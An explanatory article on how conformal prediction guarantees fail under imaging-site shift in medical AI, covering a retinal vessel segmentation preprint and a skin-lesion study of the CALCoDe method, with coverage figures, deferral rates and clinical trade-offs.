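The guarantee also holds only on average across all patients. If 5% of patients have a certain disease, prediction sets that always omit it can still contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients.

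### A broken guarantee in retinal images

*Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports how such a guarantee failed under shifts between three public collections of retinal photographs, each from a different camera and population. The task was segmentation, in which a network marks the pixels that belong to blood vessels. Conformal risk control, a related method, sets the threshold for marking a pixel so that the network misses, on average, at most a chosen share of vessel pixels.

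The researchers set a 15% limit on missed vessel pixels and calibrated the threshold on one image collection. On a harder collection, the network missed 27% while the certified limit was still 15%, and nobody could have detected the discrepancy without labels.

Temperature scaling and similar methods cannot fix this. The preprint proves that they leave exactly the same pixels marked, because the threshold moves along with the probabilities. Giving more weight to calibration images that resemble those from the new site restores the guarantee in theory, but a classifier could tell the sites apart perfectly from their features, so there were no similar images to weight.

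Six labelled images from the new site were enough to restore a valid certificate. For a limit of 15%, that is the smallest number the standard formula allows. It requires

$\dfrac{n\hat R+1}{n+1}\le0.15$

where $\hat R$ is the average share of vessel pixels missed on the $n$ labelled images. With five images the left side is at least 0.167. With six it can be as low as 0.143, but only if the network misses less than 1% of vessel pixels on those images. If the researchers used this formula and limit, the network probably had to mark many pixels that were not vessels.

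These results don't show how often a set of diagnoses would omit the true one. The consequences of missing a quarter of vessel pixels also depend on which vessels are missing, so the figure can't be read as the share of patients missed.

### A missed diagnosis in skin images

In a July 2026 preprint, Akhtar and Tanveer tested four CLIP-type models, which classify an image by matching it with written descriptions of each diagnosis. They left the models' weights unchanged and calibrated the prediction sets on HAM10000, a collection of skin images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument). The test images came from two other collections, ISIC 2019, with seven diagnoses, and PAD-UFES-20, with five. PAD-UFES-20 consists of 2,106 clinical photographs taken without a dermatoscope.

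An existing conformal method, applied to the model BiomedCLIP on ISIC 2019, was meant to produce sets of diagnoses that included the true one 95% of the time. The sets included it for 96.4% of images overall but only 77.0% of images of actinic keratosis, a skin change that can develop into cancer. They omitted it for about 86 of 374 such images. The researchers call this class-tail undercoverage.

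Standard conformal prediction with BiomedCLIP already missed many cases of actinic keratosis before the change of collection. On held-out HAM10000 images, its prediction sets included the true diagnosis for 96.0% of images overall but only 60.0% of those showing actinic keratosis, though the second figure is based on just 65 images. On ISIC 2019, the figure for actinic keratosis fell to 21.1%.

The researchers' remedy, CALCoDe, works as follows:

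1. It defers images that look unfamiliar or uncertain compared with source images.
2. For the remaining images it sets a threshold that gives more weight to nearby calibration images.
3. On validation images, it looks for diagnoses that the sets include less than 90% of the time when they are true. It adds any diagnosis with fewer than ten validation images.
4. It calculates a separate threshold for each of these diagnoses on other labelled images, and uses whichever threshold is more generous.

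Using separate images in the last step matters because a diagnosis may look weak on the validation images partly by chance. CALCoDe never removes a diagnosis that the second step included. It guarantees coverage for the protected diagnoses only if new images of each are exchangeable with the calibration images. The theory does not ensure coverage at another hospital, so it needs to be measured there.

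With BiomedCLIP on ISIC 2019, CALCoDe raised the coverage of actinic keratosis to 97.0%. It was the only method that reached 95% coverage in all eight combinations of model and collection, both overall and for the worst-covered diagnosis. It did so mostly by including almost every diagnosis in its prediction sets, which contained an average of 6.7 of the seven diagnoses on ISIC 2019 and 4.99 of the five on PAD-UFES-20.

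To find out why PAD-UFES-20 was so difficult, the researchers audited the models' features. They measured the median distance from each photograph to its ten nearest HAM10000 images, and divided the typical value by that for held-out HAM10000 images:

| Model | Distance, relative to source images | AUC of the deferral score for errors on source images | Cases deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 5.5 times | 0.70 | 83.2% |
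| OpenAI CLIP | 2.4 times | 0.47 | 0.9% |
| PubMedCLIP | 2.1 times | 0.76 | 40.3% |
| MedSigLIP | 2.8 times | 0.58 | 4.2% |

For BiomedCLIP, the ratio was 5.8 when the researchers compared only images with the same diagnosis, so a different mix of diagnoses can't explain it. A simple classifier could tell the two collections apart almost perfectly from any of the four models' features.

The deferral rates don't correspond to the distances because CALCoDe selects a different measure of reliability for each model. The measure selected for OpenAI CLIP was worse than chance at identifying errors even on source images, so the model's low deferral rate of 0.9% doesn't show that it handled the photographs well. Its prediction sets contained nearly all five diagnoses.

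Deferral also did little for coverage. The researchers had deferred 23% of cases, but when they removed deferral, average coverage across the eight combinations stayed at about 99%. The models were also weak. BiomedCLIP's most likely diagnosis was right for only 56.5% of held-out HAM10000 images, so a model trained for the task might need much smaller sets.

### When a safeguard defers most cases

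Before installing the model, a hospital can use an 83% deferral rate as a warning that its images are far from the source data in the model's feature space. This requires no local labels. Sending the deferred cases to doctors is also safer than letting the model diagnose them alone.

In everyday work, however, such a system would save a doctor almost no time. If a doctor needs five minutes to read an image and one minute to confirm a useful suggestion, a model that defers 83% of cases would reduce the average from five minutes to 4.3. But BiomedCLIP's sets for the other 17% contained nearly all five diagnoses, so even that saving would disappear. On average across the four models, CALCoDe ruled out at least one diagnosis for only 0.3% of the photographs in PAD-UFES-20.

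When there are only two possible answers, a prediction set that contains both rules out neither. On Camelyon17, Akhtar and Tanveer tested a version of CALCoDe without the extra class thresholds and counted such sets as deferrals. BiomedCLIP deferred 79% of patches and classified 92% of the rest correctly. The other models deferred at least 95%, and MedSigLIP classified only 12% of its remaining patches correctly. A high deferral rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers are reliable.

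Whether deferral is worthwhile also depends on how its burden compares with the harm of omitting a diagnosis. Akhtar and Tanveer combined errors, set size and deferrals into a single penalty, where lower is better. CALCoDe did better than the existing method (1.10 against 1.46) when an omitted diagnosis was weighted ten times as heavily as a deferral, but worse (2.01 against 1.46) when it was weighted only twice as heavily. A clinic with too few dermatologists could therefore reasonably choose a different method from one with many.

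If a hospital stops the alarms by replacing the source images in the reference set with its own, about 5% of its images will count as unusual, whatever the model's accuracy. The hospital could check whether the deferrals are justified by having doctors label a random sample of both deferred and accepted cases. If the model is right about most of the deferred cases, the safeguard is reacting to a harmless difference, and the hospital can relax it. If the model is often wrong in both groups, no cut-off will make that measure useful.
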